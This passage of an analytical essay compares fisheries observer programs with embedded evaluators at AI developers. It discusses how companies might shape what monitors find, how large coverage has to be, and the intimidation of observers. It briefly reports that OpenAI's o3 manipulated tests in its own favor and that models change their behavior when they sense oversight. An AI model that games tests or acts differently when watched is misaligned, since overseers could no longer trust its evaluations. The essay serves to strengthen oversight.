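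A company behaves strategically toward a monitor when it makes a choice in order to change what the monitor concludes. It might offer an easy project for review, or keep an unhappy engineer out of the interviews. But ordinary confidentiality and security concerns can lead to the same choices. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Giving monitors access can also create a security risk, since an intruder could steal any account that can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and each extra account adds to that risk.

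Suppose a company refuses to show evaluators the log of a training run. If it is worried about competitors, it should be willing to let the evaluators read the log as long as they keep the details out of their report, and it should protect flattering logs just as strictly. If it is worried about intruders, it should be willing to let the evaluators read the log on a company machine. A company that rejects both arrangements, or relaxes the rule for flattering logs, is probably protecting its reputation. But an outsider needs to see several such decisions to judge the company's motive, and embedded evaluation has only existed for about three months.

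Mistakes can look strategic too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report where Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how staff used the models, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. The miscounted answer probably helped Anthropic's case, but one wrong entry in a small survey is consistent with carelessness.

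### Choosing the work and the dates

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments within that run, subject to agreed limits on access and resources. This is like placing a fisheries observer on one unusual trip. A company's biggest run probably gets more attention from senior staff than a routine one, so the monitoring may be better and the logs tidier. New kinds of misbehavior may also appear there first. The run is therefore a sensible place to look for the worst failures, but a poor sample for estimating how often OpenAI's training goes wrong.

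The choice of the largest run is weak evidence that OpenAI was being strategic, because "largest" is a fixed criterion that leaves less room to offer a flattering run than "representative" would. It would be more suspicious if METR had asked for other runs and OpenAI had refused.

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI has a different limit, which is that it tests only specific claims. It will test four about subversion, such as the claim that training did not reward it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Specific claims are useful because they can turn out to be false, but a developer can do well by claiming little, so someone also has to ask what is missing from the list. For instance, none of the four claims is about whether managers acted on warnings from staff. Apollo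 can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work under what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which it considers an essential part of the pilot. These rights don't widen the assessment, but they make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a broad one.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark results from unreleased models and measurements from its training, and let METR ask researchers what the figures meant. METR also learned when a model had become available to most employees, so it could place a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. The access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. In that respect it had less access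 than in an exercise earlier in the year, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer.

A short deadline can limit findings even if the company withholds nothing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint about how long it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favor, and OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. A company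 racing a competitor would set deadlines like these whether or not it had anything to hide. They would be stronger evidence of its motives if it gave evaluators more time with the models it expected to do well.

Embedded evaluators stay longer, but everyone knows when they will arrive and leave. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI begin in early December, so a team that wanted to avoid scrutiny could finish a sensitive run in November or delay it until late January. Nothing suggests that any team did. METR's exercise in early 2026 partly addressed this problem by requiring each company to supply its most capable internal model at the time. It is harder for a developer to hide a model its staff already use than to postpone a release.

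### Staff and internal messages

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes a list of pre-approved employees. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. Such a list can protect trade secrets that have nothing to do with subversion and keep outsiders from interrupting everyone's work, but it also means that an employee who isn't on it can't take a worry to Apollo in confidence. Similarly, if a skipper had to be told before any deckhand spoke to the observer, the skipper would learn of most complaints before the agency did.

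Apollo also can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. Some check is reasonable, since an employee can be mistaken, but this means that interviews mainly help Apollo decide what to investigate.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that evaluators need interviews because employees tell them what the evaluators have missed. An evaluator could have every checkpoint from a training run and still not know when the engineers were worried.

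Von Arx also said that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. A fisheries observer eats with the crew and overhears a good deal. Staff at a software company have many such conversations in writing, and an evaluator who can't read them may never find out that someone raised an alarm and a colleague dismissed it.

Confidentiality is a good reason to keep outsiders out of some Slack channels, such as those with legal advice, personnel matters or customers' data, but a poor reason to keep them out of channels where engineers discuss the run that METR is studying. Security does not require closing those channels either, since OpenAI could let evaluators read the messages on a company laptop. The ban on Slack is therefore harder to justify than the list of employees. However, sorting through a large company's channels takes time,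 and for a pilot it is easier to refuse access to all of them.

Giving evaluators access to Slack would create its own observer effect. Staff who know that outsiders are reading may write more carefully or move sensitive conversations to phone calls. Evaluators could partly avoid this by reading messages from before the company announced the program.

Anthropic's terms are looser. The company encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR's assessment drew on informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster AI made their own work. METR treated the average answer in October, about 12 times, as very loose evidence. Staff also disagreed about how much of the company's overall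 acceleration came from AI. If Anthropic had coached them, their answers would probably have been more alike.

OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The lack of standards is real, but it doesn't explain the narrow access, because Anthropic also lacked standards when it gave METR wider access a month earlier. The promise of deeper access can be checked against METR's second assessment and Transluce's fuller one. If those come with the same lists and the same ban on Slack, it will be hard to attribute the restrictions to inexperience.

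### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic wrote public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report, and METR read both. In the public version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

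The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out how close the guess was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it. Those omissions matter because METR concluded that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and readers had little reason to suspect this from the public wording.

METR's later work shows how uncertain the figure was. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but different assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI, so if the overall rate doubled, AI alone would account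 for a factor of about 1.8. These figures describe October and don't measure quite the same thing as Anthropic's August statement, but they suggest that nobody could have been confident in July whether the answer was above or below two.

The sentence alone can't show whether Anthropic worded it to reassure people, because an editor who only wanted a shorter report might have cut the same caveats. Evaluators who have both versions could look for a pattern by collecting every statement that differs in substance and asking readers who don't know which version is which to pick the more reassuring wording. If the edits favored neither direction, readers would pick the public wording about half the time. With 20 statements, chance alone would produce 15 or more reassuring edits only about 2 percent of the time. Cutting caveats tends to make any text sound more confident, so the people who made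 the cuts would still need to explain a lopsided count.

The comparison works only if the private version is candid. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR, under earlier and narrower terms. It relied solely on the internal report and described itself as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can find flaws in its argument, but they can't tell whether it omits something. Now that Anthropic's staff know outsiders read the private version, they may write it as carefully as the public one.

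### Evidence of intent

These facts show that OpenAI delivered less than Sam Altman promised, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic limited its evaluators in order to change their findings. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its program as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of September 12. To him this looks like a retreat from that much stronger commitment, though he hopes the pilot will lead to it. A company might retreat from such a promise because of the cost, because its lawyers object, or because it fears what evaluators would find.

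Anthropic's August report contains some evidence that the company isn't concealing its problems. Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its contractors' chats (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also disclosed an unreleased model that it has no plans to ship, and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the company did not have to reveal all this and that he was moderately reassured, provided that it wasn't silently omitting the worst. That proviso matters because a company could admit to problems it has already fixed to gain trust. But a company mainly concerned with its image would probably have kept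 quiet about the filters.

A change in access after a bad finding would be better evidence of strategy. If Apollo's first report is unfavorable and OpenAI then shortens the list of employees, few people will believe that trade secrets were the reason. Evaluators could make such patterns easier to see by logging every request with its date, the answer and the reason given. Before each request, they should also note whether they expect the material to reflect well or badly on the company. A company that cares only about secrecy should refuse requests for favorable and unfavorable material about equally often when the material is equally sensitive.

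### Testing for an observer effect at a developer

AI developers, like fishing fleets with their landing records, accumulate records whether or not an observer is present. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes several sources of such records, including automated monitoring of how staff use models internally, reviews of proposed code changes, and a review before a model is used internally. Evaluators could use these records to calculate, for instance, the share of monitoring alerts that a team closes without a written explanation. They should choose such measures in writing before a visit and not tell the team which ones. The company would have to preserve the records, preferably with a copy that its staff can't edit.

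The evaluators would then compare the same team before, during and after the visit, much as the triplet test compares consecutive trips by one vessel. They would also need a team that received no visit, to allow for changes across the whole company. If V is the measure for the visited team and C is the measure for the comparison team,

effect = [V(during) − average of V(before) and V(after)] − [C(during) − average of C(before) and C(after)].

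Here are invented figures for the share of alerts that each team closed without an explanation.

| Team | Eight weeks before | Eight weeks during | Eight weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited | 40% | 25% | 38% |
| Comparison | 36% | 33% | 34% |

The visited team's share was 14 points lower during the visit than the average of the periods before and after, and the comparison team's share was 2 points lower, so the estimated observer effect is a drop of 12 points. If each team handled 200 alerts in each period, the 95 percent confidence interval is a drop of between 1 and 23 points. This interval is too narrow, because a single incident can set off dozens of alerts and staff will tend to close them all in the same way.

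A larger problem is that something else may have happened to the visited team in those eight weeks. Evaluators can reduce this risk by visiting several teams chosen at random. There are 220 ways to pick three teams out of twelve, so if the visits had no effect, the chance that the three visited teams would show a larger average drop than any other three is 1 in 220. With only one visited team, the chance is 1 in 12, so the result would be too weak to rely on.

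The evaluators should also choose what to examine, without warning the company in advance. If a company completes 40 training runs in a quarter, tidies up the records of ten, and selects five runs for review itself, it can make sure that all five are tidy. If the evaluators draw five at random instead, the chance that all five are tidy is about one in 2,600. They can also make the draw after the quarter has ended, because they can often read old logs, whereas a fisheries observer can't go back and watch earlier hauls.

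Several things could still mislead them, most likely the release schedule, since a team rushing to finish a model will handle alerts differently from one that has just shipped. Evaluators also take up staff time. An engineer who spends an afternoon answering their questions has less time for alerts, just as a fishing crew slows down to make room for an observer. Staff may write more explanations during a visit without investigating any more thoroughly, which would improve the records but not the conduct. The comparison team will probably also know that evaluators are in the building. If it becomes more careful as well, the calculation will underestimate the effect.

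A new model may also trigger more alerts, or different ones. Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI has shown that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behavior, so models may react to being watched. A drop in alerts during a visit could therefore come from a change in the behavior of the staff or of the models. To separate the two, evaluators could keep any mention of the visit out of the material the models see, or at least measure how staff handle alerts separately from the number of alerts.

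The periods before and after the visit are also hard to compare. If the visited team's share had stayed at 25 percent after the evaluators left, their advice might have been good, or the share might already have been falling for some other reason. At Anthropic, METR had reviewed several risk reports over the previous year and was receiving internal data by August 12, so the company has had no recent period entirely free of outside attention. Anthropic's evaluators are also supposed to stay permanently, so there would be no period after the visit, and they would have to compare teams as they moved from one to the next. OpenAI's short visits suit the test better because they end, but the evaluators would need records from teams and months that their current agreements may not cover.

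## How much has to be watched

A program's coverage rate is the share of fishing trips, days, hooks or other units that its observers watch. Rates range from zero to 100 percent, sometimes among vessels catching tuna in the same ocean. They vary partly because of cost and partly because managers want observers for different purposes. A rate that gives a decent estimate of a fleet's discards may be far too low to detect a rare event or to stop crews from breaking the rules.

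### Coverage rates at sea

Roughly 2,000 longliners fish in the western and central Pacific, trailing lines that carry thousands of baited hooks. Since 2012, the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) has required observers to cover only 5 percent of this fishing, according to Sharks Pacific's *The Invisible Catch* (2026). Since 2010, it has required an observer on every purse seiner, a vessel that closes a large net around a whole school.

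Part of the reason is that some longliners stay at sea for many months and unload onto other vessels, which makes placing an observer slow and expensive. Pacific island states, which supply most of the region's observers, can also probably insist on them more easily for vessels that want to fish in their waters than for vessels on the high seas. In 2024, data from the island programs covered 97 percent of the tropical purse seine fishery and about 2 percent of the longline fishery.

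Those shares come from *Status of Observer Data Management* (Panizza, Vidal and colleagues, 2026), which also compares the rules with actual coverage. Observers from all programs covered 6.7 percent of longline hooks in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2025, according to the data received so far. On purse seiners, Panizza and colleagues could confirm an observer on 85 percent of trips in 2025, compared with 15 percent in 2021, when the pandemic led to waivers of the rule.

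A coverage rate also depends on what people count. WCPFC members choose their own unit for measuring coverage on longliners, such as trips or days at sea. Vanuatu reported observers on 6 of 48 trips in 2024, or 12.5 percent, but the data it submitted showed 5 of 118 trips, or 4.2 percent. Most of the difference comes from the total number of trips.

*An evaluation of Regional Fisheries Management Organization at-sea compliance monitoring* (Ewell, Hocevar and colleagues, 2020) compared the rules of 17 RFMOs as of January 2019. Fourteen had some regional policy on observers, and the three without one mainly managed salmon. Only three required an observer on every fishing vessel, and one of those, in the northwest Atlantic, let members apply to reduce coverage to 25 percent. The table gives some of the rules.

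| Region or body | Required observer coverage, January 2019 |
|---|---|
| Western and central Pacific tuna | 5% of longliners, 100% of purse seiners |
| Eastern Pacific tuna | 5% of longliners, 100% of purse seiners |
| Indian Ocean tuna | 5% of vessels |
| Atlantic bluefin tuna | 20% of longliners, 100% of purse seiners |
| Southern Indian Ocean, bottom fishing | 20% of longliners, 100% of trawlers |
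| Antarctic | 100% for toothfish, 75% for krill |
| Northwest Atlantic | 100%, reducible to 25% |

Ewell and colleagues studied the rules, not how well fleets followed them. But they cite a review that found most members of the eastern Pacific commission missed even the 5 percent requirement between 2015 and 2018.

Some rules were already due to tighten. Required coverage on Antarctic krill vessels was to reach 100 percent after the 2019/20 season, and the Atlantic tuna commission had agreed to require at least 10 percent on longliners fishing for tropical tunas by 2022. The WCPFC has since made 10 percent longline coverage a condition of higher catch limits for bigeye tuna, according to FiskerForum. But it did not change its general 5 percent rule at its 2025 meeting, as the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation complained in World Fishing's *Delivering on science while delaying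 monitoring for Pacific tuna fisheries*. The WCPFC's own scientists have repeatedly called that level too low to estimate bycatch reliably or check compliance. Their latest recommendation to expand coverage, with observers and cameras, was before the Commission in December 2026, according to Ligaiula's *WCPFC urged to strengthen monitoring of fishing impacts on marine species* (2026).

The United States sets very different rates of observer coverage for its own Pacific longliners. For 2026, NOAA Fisheries (2025) chose 7 percent for Hawaii vessels that fish with deep hooks and kept the rate at 100 percent for those that fish with shallow hooks, which are more likely to catch sea turtles. It kept the deep-set rate low partly to free money for cameras.

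### New England's 100 percent target

New England's groundfish fleet used to carry observers on between a tenth and a third of its trips, and the target is now nearly every trip. In the 2010s, NMFS (also called NOAA Fisheries) calculated a yearly target meant to keep the sampling error in its discard estimates within a set limit. The target for 2018 was 15 percent, according to an agency notice in Saving Seafood's *NOAA Fisheries Announces At-Sea Monitoring 2018 Coverage Levels for Groundfish Sector Fishery* (2018).

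In September of that year, the agency told the managers of the fleet's sectors that coverage was well below the target. The *NOAA Report* from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, put coverage at 6 or 7 percent of trips.

Targets rose quickly after that. NOAA Fisheries (2021) set 40 percent for the 2021 fishing year, which began in May. In December, with money from Congress to reimburse vessels for monitoring, NOAA Fisheries (2021) set 99 percent for 2022. According to AP's *Feds boost New England fishing monitoring coverage to 100%* (2022), the federal government approved a permanent change to 100 percent in April 2022. The change was supposed to replace the yearly calculation.

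The agency still announces a target every year because the level depends on how much money Congress provides. NOAA Fisheries (2023) set the target at 90 percent for 2023. For 2024, NOAA Fisheries announced a preliminary target of 100 percent before it knew its budget. The 2026 target is also a preliminary 100 percent, and the final figure awaits congressional approval of a spending plan, according to the Federal Register's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Northeast Multispecies Fishery* (2026). Vessels can carry cameras on all their groundfish trips instead of human monitors. Some trips are exempt because of where the vessels fish and the large mesh they use. These percentages are all targets, and the 2018 figures show that a program can fall well short of its target.

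### Estimating a total

The old New England method addressed only sampling error, the chance gap between the observed trips and the whole fleet. Suppose a fleet makes N trips, observers join a randomly chosen share c of them, and s is the standard deviation of discards per trip divided by the average. The 95 percent margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is roughly

margin = 1.96 × s × √((1 − c) / cN).

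Precision depends mostly on the number of observed trips, cN, so observing a small percentage of a large fleet's trips can give a fairly precise estimate.

An observer effect produces a different kind of error. Suppose crews normally discard an amount d per trip, but discard a fraction e less when an observer is aboard. Scientists who apply the observed average to all trips estimate a total of Nd(1 − e). The true total is Nd(1 − ce), because only the observed trips had lower discards. The error, as a share of the true total, is therefore

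error = −e(1 − c) / (1 − ce).

This formula doesn't include the number of trips, so a bigger fleet doesn't help. The table compares the two errors for an invented fleet that makes 1,000 trips a year, with s = 1.5 and e = 0.2.

| Coverage | Margin from sampling | Error from the observer effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±41% | −19% |
| 20% | ±19% | −17% |
| 60% | ±8% | −9% |
| 90% | ±3% | −2% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

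If the fleet made 10,000 trips instead, 5 percent coverage would give a margin of only ±13 percent. An agency's published estimate would then look precise, but the observer effect would still make it 19 percent too low.

Raising coverage reduces the observer effect's error only by leaving fewer trips unwatched. In this example, keeping the error below 5 percent requires coverage of about 79 percent. At 100 percent the error disappears because no unwatched trips are left to misjudge, even though crews may still behave differently than they would if left alone. The formula also assumes the program chooses trips at random. If it doesn't, a deployment effect adds further error, in either direction.

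The same distinction applies to surveys inside an AI company. Asking more people would fix the small sample that METR criticized in Anthropic's staff survey, but METR also cited its earlier research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. If staff tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, asking ten times as many produces the same overestimate with a smaller margin of error.

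### Catching rare events

Managers may also want to know whether something happens at all, such as a vessel drowning a turtle of an endangered species. If it happens on k separate trips in a year and observers join a random share c of trips, the chance that they see at least one case is

1 − (1 − c)^k.

With three cases and 5 percent coverage, the chance of seeing at least one is about 14 percent. At 20 percent coverage the chance is 49 percent, and raising it to 95 percent requires coverage of about 63 percent.

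At low coverage, a year without a sighting is therefore weak evidence that there were few cases. With 5 percent coverage, observers would still have a 5 percent chance of missing every case even if there were as many as 58. Estimates of the total are also poor. Scientists would estimate zero if observers saw none of the three turtles, and 20 if they saw one.

These figures assume that an observer notices every case on an observed trip. If observers watch only 60 percent of hauls because they have to sleep, then 5 percent coverage of trips means 3 percent coverage of hauls, and the chance of seeing any of the three cases drops to about 9 percent.

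How much observers need to cover depends on the aim. WWF's *Observer Programmes* (2006), a report by the consultancy Marine Resources Assessment Group, gives an example from the North Sea whitefish fishery, where observers covered about 0.25 percent of trips or days. The consultants calculated that meeting European precision requirements for bycatch estimates would take about three times as much sampling, or less than 1 percent. Checking rumors of illegal landings, or monitoring catches of birds and seals, would take 20 to 40 times as much, or 5 to 10 percent. Even that would miss anything that happened on only a handful of trips.

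### Deterring violations

The formula for rare events also assumes that having an observer aboard doesn't affect whether the event happens. That is reasonable for accidentally catching a turtle but not for deliberate dumping, because a captain can wait for a trip without an observer. Ten percent coverage then prevents dumping on 10 percent of trips and may have little effect on the rest.

Low coverage deters much better if crews can't tell which trips will be checked. Suppose dumping a load of cod saves a captain $2,000 and the penalty is $20,000. If the agency checks a random 15 percent of trips after they end, the expected penalty for dumping is $3,000, which is more than the captain saves. The break-even point is checking 10 percent of trips, or 20 percent if only half of the checks on guilty trips end in a penalty.

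A human observer can't work this way, since the crew knows when one is aboard. Cameras that run on every trip can, because reviewers choose later which recordings to watch. Programs that rely on people usually have to cover every trip if they want to deter violations. WWF says that partial coverage is not usually used for compliance, and that full coverage also has the advantage of treating all vessels alike. Full coverage is expensive. Alaska's program has a 2026 budget of $4.75 million for the part of its fleet with partial coverage, and expects to monitor 4,649 days there. That is about $1,000 a day, even though many of those days are monitored by cameras instead of people.

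### Who picks the trips

Both formulas depend on random selection, which the vessel's owner has reasons to avoid. Suppose a vessel makes ten trips, with discards of 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120, 150, 180 and 220 kilograms, for a total of 1,000, and the owner has to carry an observer on three of them. If the owner can predict which three trips will have the lowest discards and picks those, the agency will observe an average of 30 kilograms per trip and estimate a total of 300. If the agency picks at random, its estimate will still be wrong in most years, but the errors will tend to cancel out over many vessels.

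Alaska's captains had some of this freedom until 2013, when NMFS took over the choice and began selecting individual trips. Under NMFS's *2026 Annual Deployment Plan for Observers and Electronic Monitoring* (2026), owners in the partial coverage group enter each planned trip in an NMFS database, and the system randomly selects which trips to monitor. If a trip is selected for an observer, a contractor hired by NMFS sends one.

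The agency varies the rate by gear and area. In 2026, it plans to put observers on 10 percent of trips by hook and pot vessels in the Gulf of Alaska, and on 53 percent of trips by trawlers in the partial coverage group in the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands. That works out to about 183 observed trips for the hook and pot vessels and about 15 for the trawlers, which make fewer than 30 trips a year and so need a high rate to produce a useful sample. Vessels in the full coverage group, which land most of the groundfish, have a person or a camera aboard on every trip.

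The reform left some gaps. Vessels under 40 feet long and those fishing with jigs (lines that a crew jerks up and down) cannot be selected, so any estimate of their discards has to come from other vessels, which may fish differently. Captains can also still change how they fish on selected trips.

### Choosing a unit at an AI developer

A fishing trip is a convenient unit for measuring observer coverage because it has a clear start and end and involves one vessel. AI developers have several possible units, so a company can look heavily monitored by one measure and barely monitored by another.

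A training run is the closest equivalent to a fishing trip, but runs differ enormously in size. If a company does 100 runs in a year and the largest uses half of its computing power, an evaluator who studies only that run has covered 1 percent of the runs and 50 percent of the computing. METR took this approach when it assessed OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Alaska's mixture of coverage rates would suit this problem. Evaluators would examine every run above a certain size and a random sample of the others. The sample is necessary because a company might otherwise move questionable work into smaller runs.

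Checkpoints are more like hauls within a trip. Neighboring checkpoints tend to behave alike, so evaluators can space out their tests. If a run produces 200 checkpoints and they test every tenth one from a random starting point, they have a chance to see any behavior that lasts ten checkpoints or more. If a behavior lasts only four, they have a 40 percent chance of testing a checkpoint that shows it.

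Internal uses are far more numerous. They include every conversation an employee has with an unreleased model and every task a model carries out inside the company. Most are routine, so random samples work well for measuring everyday problems but poorly for finding serious incidents.

Decisions are the fewest of the things to watch and sometimes the most important. They include letting staff use a new model, switching off a safety filter, and leaving a caveat out of a public report. Random sampling makes less sense for decisions because one bad one can matter more than all the others. Evaluators should try to see every decision of the most serious kinds.

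### What six people can cover

Six people working for four months, like Apollo's team at OpenAI, put in about 500 working days. If half of that goes to meetings, setting up tests and writing, about 250 days remain for examining things. The table shows how much those days would cover, based on guesses about how long each unit takes. Each row uses all 250 days.

| Unit | Assumed time for each | Number covered |
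|---|---|---|
| Training run | 10 days | 25 |
| Decision | 2 days | 125 |
| Checkpoint | 1 day | 250 |
| Conversation with a model | 10 minutes | 12,000 |

Twenty-five training runs could include most of the important ones a company does in a few months. But ten days is probably too short to search a run thoroughly, and METR is devoting a whole assessment to one run. A team that wants to cover runs, checkpoints and decisions together can cover only a fraction of each. Transluce has only six weeks at OpenAI, so it can cover even less unless its team is much larger.

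Reading conversations one by one is a hopeless way to find rare problems. In its story on Anthropic's missing biological weapons filters, The Next Web reported 133 million contractor chats in eleven months, an average of about 48 million every four months. A team that read 12,000 of those 48 million would see one in 4,000. If 50 of the 48 million contained something dangerous, the team would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of them.

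The same 12,000 chats would give a good estimate of how often a common fault occurs. If 2 percent of chats showed a fault such as a model overstating what it had done, a random sample of that size would measure the rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. An embedded team could therefore publish good estimates of everyday failures while knowing almost nothing about rare ones.

### Where logs allow full coverage

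Six people can't read every internal conversation and model action, but if the developer records them all, evaluators can have an AI model screen them and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Screening everything, even with a mediocre model, can work better than reading a small sample. A screen with a 30 percent chance of catching each dangerous case has a 66 percent chance of catching at least one of three, compared with 14 percent for a perfect reader who covers 5 percent of the records.

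That comparison assumes the screen's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. A screen that cannot detect one method of tampering with a training run will probably miss all three cases. Evaluators can look for such gaps by planting invented cases in a copy of the logs and counting how many the screen flags, but they can only plant the kinds of cases they have thought of.

Full coverage by logs is most realistic for activity that already passes through a computer system, such as training runs, code changes, and access to model weights. But logged activity may go unexamined. Panizza and colleagues confirmed observers on 85 percent of Pacific purse seine trips in 2025. By mid-2026, they had received data from 82 percent of trips but had entered data from only 42 percent into their database. A developer or evaluator that claims full coverage should therefore say how much activity the company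 logged, how much of it was screened by software, and how much was read by a person.

Evaluators also need to know whether the list of units is complete. For its February report, Anthropic relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and shared some of this evidence with METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator in that position can't tell what share of the evidence it has read.

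Fisheries scientists in the Pacific partly get around this problem by counting trips from satellite tracking instead of owners' reports. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is the record of how much work its chips did. If the runs on the company's list account for only 90 percent of the computing its clusters delivered, evaluators can ask what used the rest. The company could still hide small experiments in a gap that size, but not a very large run.

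Decisions are harder to log completely. A company's systems can record when someone gives staff access to a model or switches off a filter, since both require a change to the software. But if a manager hears a warning in a meeting and doesn't act on it, evaluators will usually find out only if someone who was there tells them.

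## Intimidation of observers and of people who talk to them

A company can dismiss employees who say too much to a monitor. At sea, the pressure falls mostly on the observer, who works alone among the crew and usually can't leave until the vessel returns to port.

### From obstruction to violence

The mildest form of intimidation is obstruction. Jaclyn Smith, a special agent in NOAA's Office of Law Enforcement, told Eaton (2018) that crew members in Alaska had stood directly in front of observers who were trying to sample, or had piled things on the sampling station when they knew a sample was due. A crew can also ostracize an observer by refusing to speak to them at meals or help with heavy baskets. Threats are more serious, and physical and sexual assault are more serious still. A few observers have died or disappeared at sea, and no one has established why.

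Living aboard the vessel makes intimidation easier. Jeroue and colleagues, who studied harassment in Alaska's observer program, point to the isolation, the confined space, the valuable property at stake and the large differences in power. The skipper controls the observer's food, bunk and route home, and often the only radio. An observer who reports a threat may have to eat dinner that evening with the person who made it. Nearly all the witnesses work for the vessel, and if somebody goes overboard, the body and much of the evidence are usually lost.

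Harassment can damage the data even when it has nothing to do with the catch. An observer avoiding one deckhand may spend less time on deck and miss part of a haul. The damage will be worse if the crews with the most to hide are also the most threatening. Suppose nine observed trips each discard 100 kilograms of fish and a tenth discards 300, for a total of 1,200. If fear leads the observer on the tenth trip to record only half of its discards, the recorded total falls to 1,050, which is 12.5 percent too low. The program still counts the trip as observed, so the missing data doesn't change its coverage rate.

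### How often it happens in Alaska

Some of the best figures come from Alaska, where 350 to 400 observers work each year. NOAA's enforcement office started with small anonymous surveys. Alaska Public Media's *NOAA law enforcement researches sexual harassment, assault among fisheries observers* (2018) reports replies from 21 women and 31 men for 2016, and from 21 women and 26 men for 2017. With 21 replies, an estimate that half the women had been harassed would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

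Besides having small samples, the surveys may overstate how common harassment is, because people who have been harassed may be more likely to answer them. Official statements understate it, because many victims never file one.

Jeroue and colleagues combined the two sources, using data from 2016 to 2022. They used the anonymous surveys to estimate the share of victims who file an official statement, called the disclosure rate, and then divided the number of observers who filed statements by that rate. The overall disclosure rate was 45 percent, according to NOAA Fisheries. Here is the calculation for an invented year in which 50 of 375 observers file a statement:

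50 / 0.45 = 111 victims, or about 30 percent of observers.

The estimated number of victims depends heavily on the disclosure rate. The same 50 statements would imply 143 victims at a rate of 35 percent and 91 at 55 percent.

The study estimated that 22 to 38 percent of observers were harassed each year, according to E&E News' *NOAA fisheries monitors face regular harassment in Alaska, study says*. The rates were 24 to 60 percent for women and 12 to 24 percent for men, according to Undercurrent News' *More than half of harassment incidents of US fisheries observers not reported* (2025). The most common category, ahead of sexual harassment and assault, combined intimidation and coercion with hostile work environments. The Juneau Empire reports that a third of survey respondents who had been sexually harassed had also been sexually assaulted.

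The estimate from this method would not be biased just because victims were more likely than other observers to answer the survey. But it would understate harassment if victims who don't report it officially also ignore the survey, because the true disclosure rate would then be below 45 percent.

The study also gives some evidence about why observers keep quiet. The disclosure rate depended on the type of harassment but did not seem to depend on the observer's gender or experience, which suggests that inexperience is not the main reason for silence. Other possible reasons are harder to measure. Observers may doubt that a report will achieve anything, and few of the violations they report do end in punishment. *Fisheries observers as enforcement assets*, by Faunce, Smith and colleagues, examines this using 21 years of records from the North Pacific. Most of the observers who answered the surveys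 were 29 or younger, and people at the start of a career may also worry about being seen as difficult.

A low disclosure rate makes it hard to tell whether a reform has worked. Suppose better training reduces the number of victims from 150 to 120 and raises the disclosure rate from 30 to 45 percent. Official statements would rise from 45 to 54, even though there were a fifth fewer victims.

### Keith Davis

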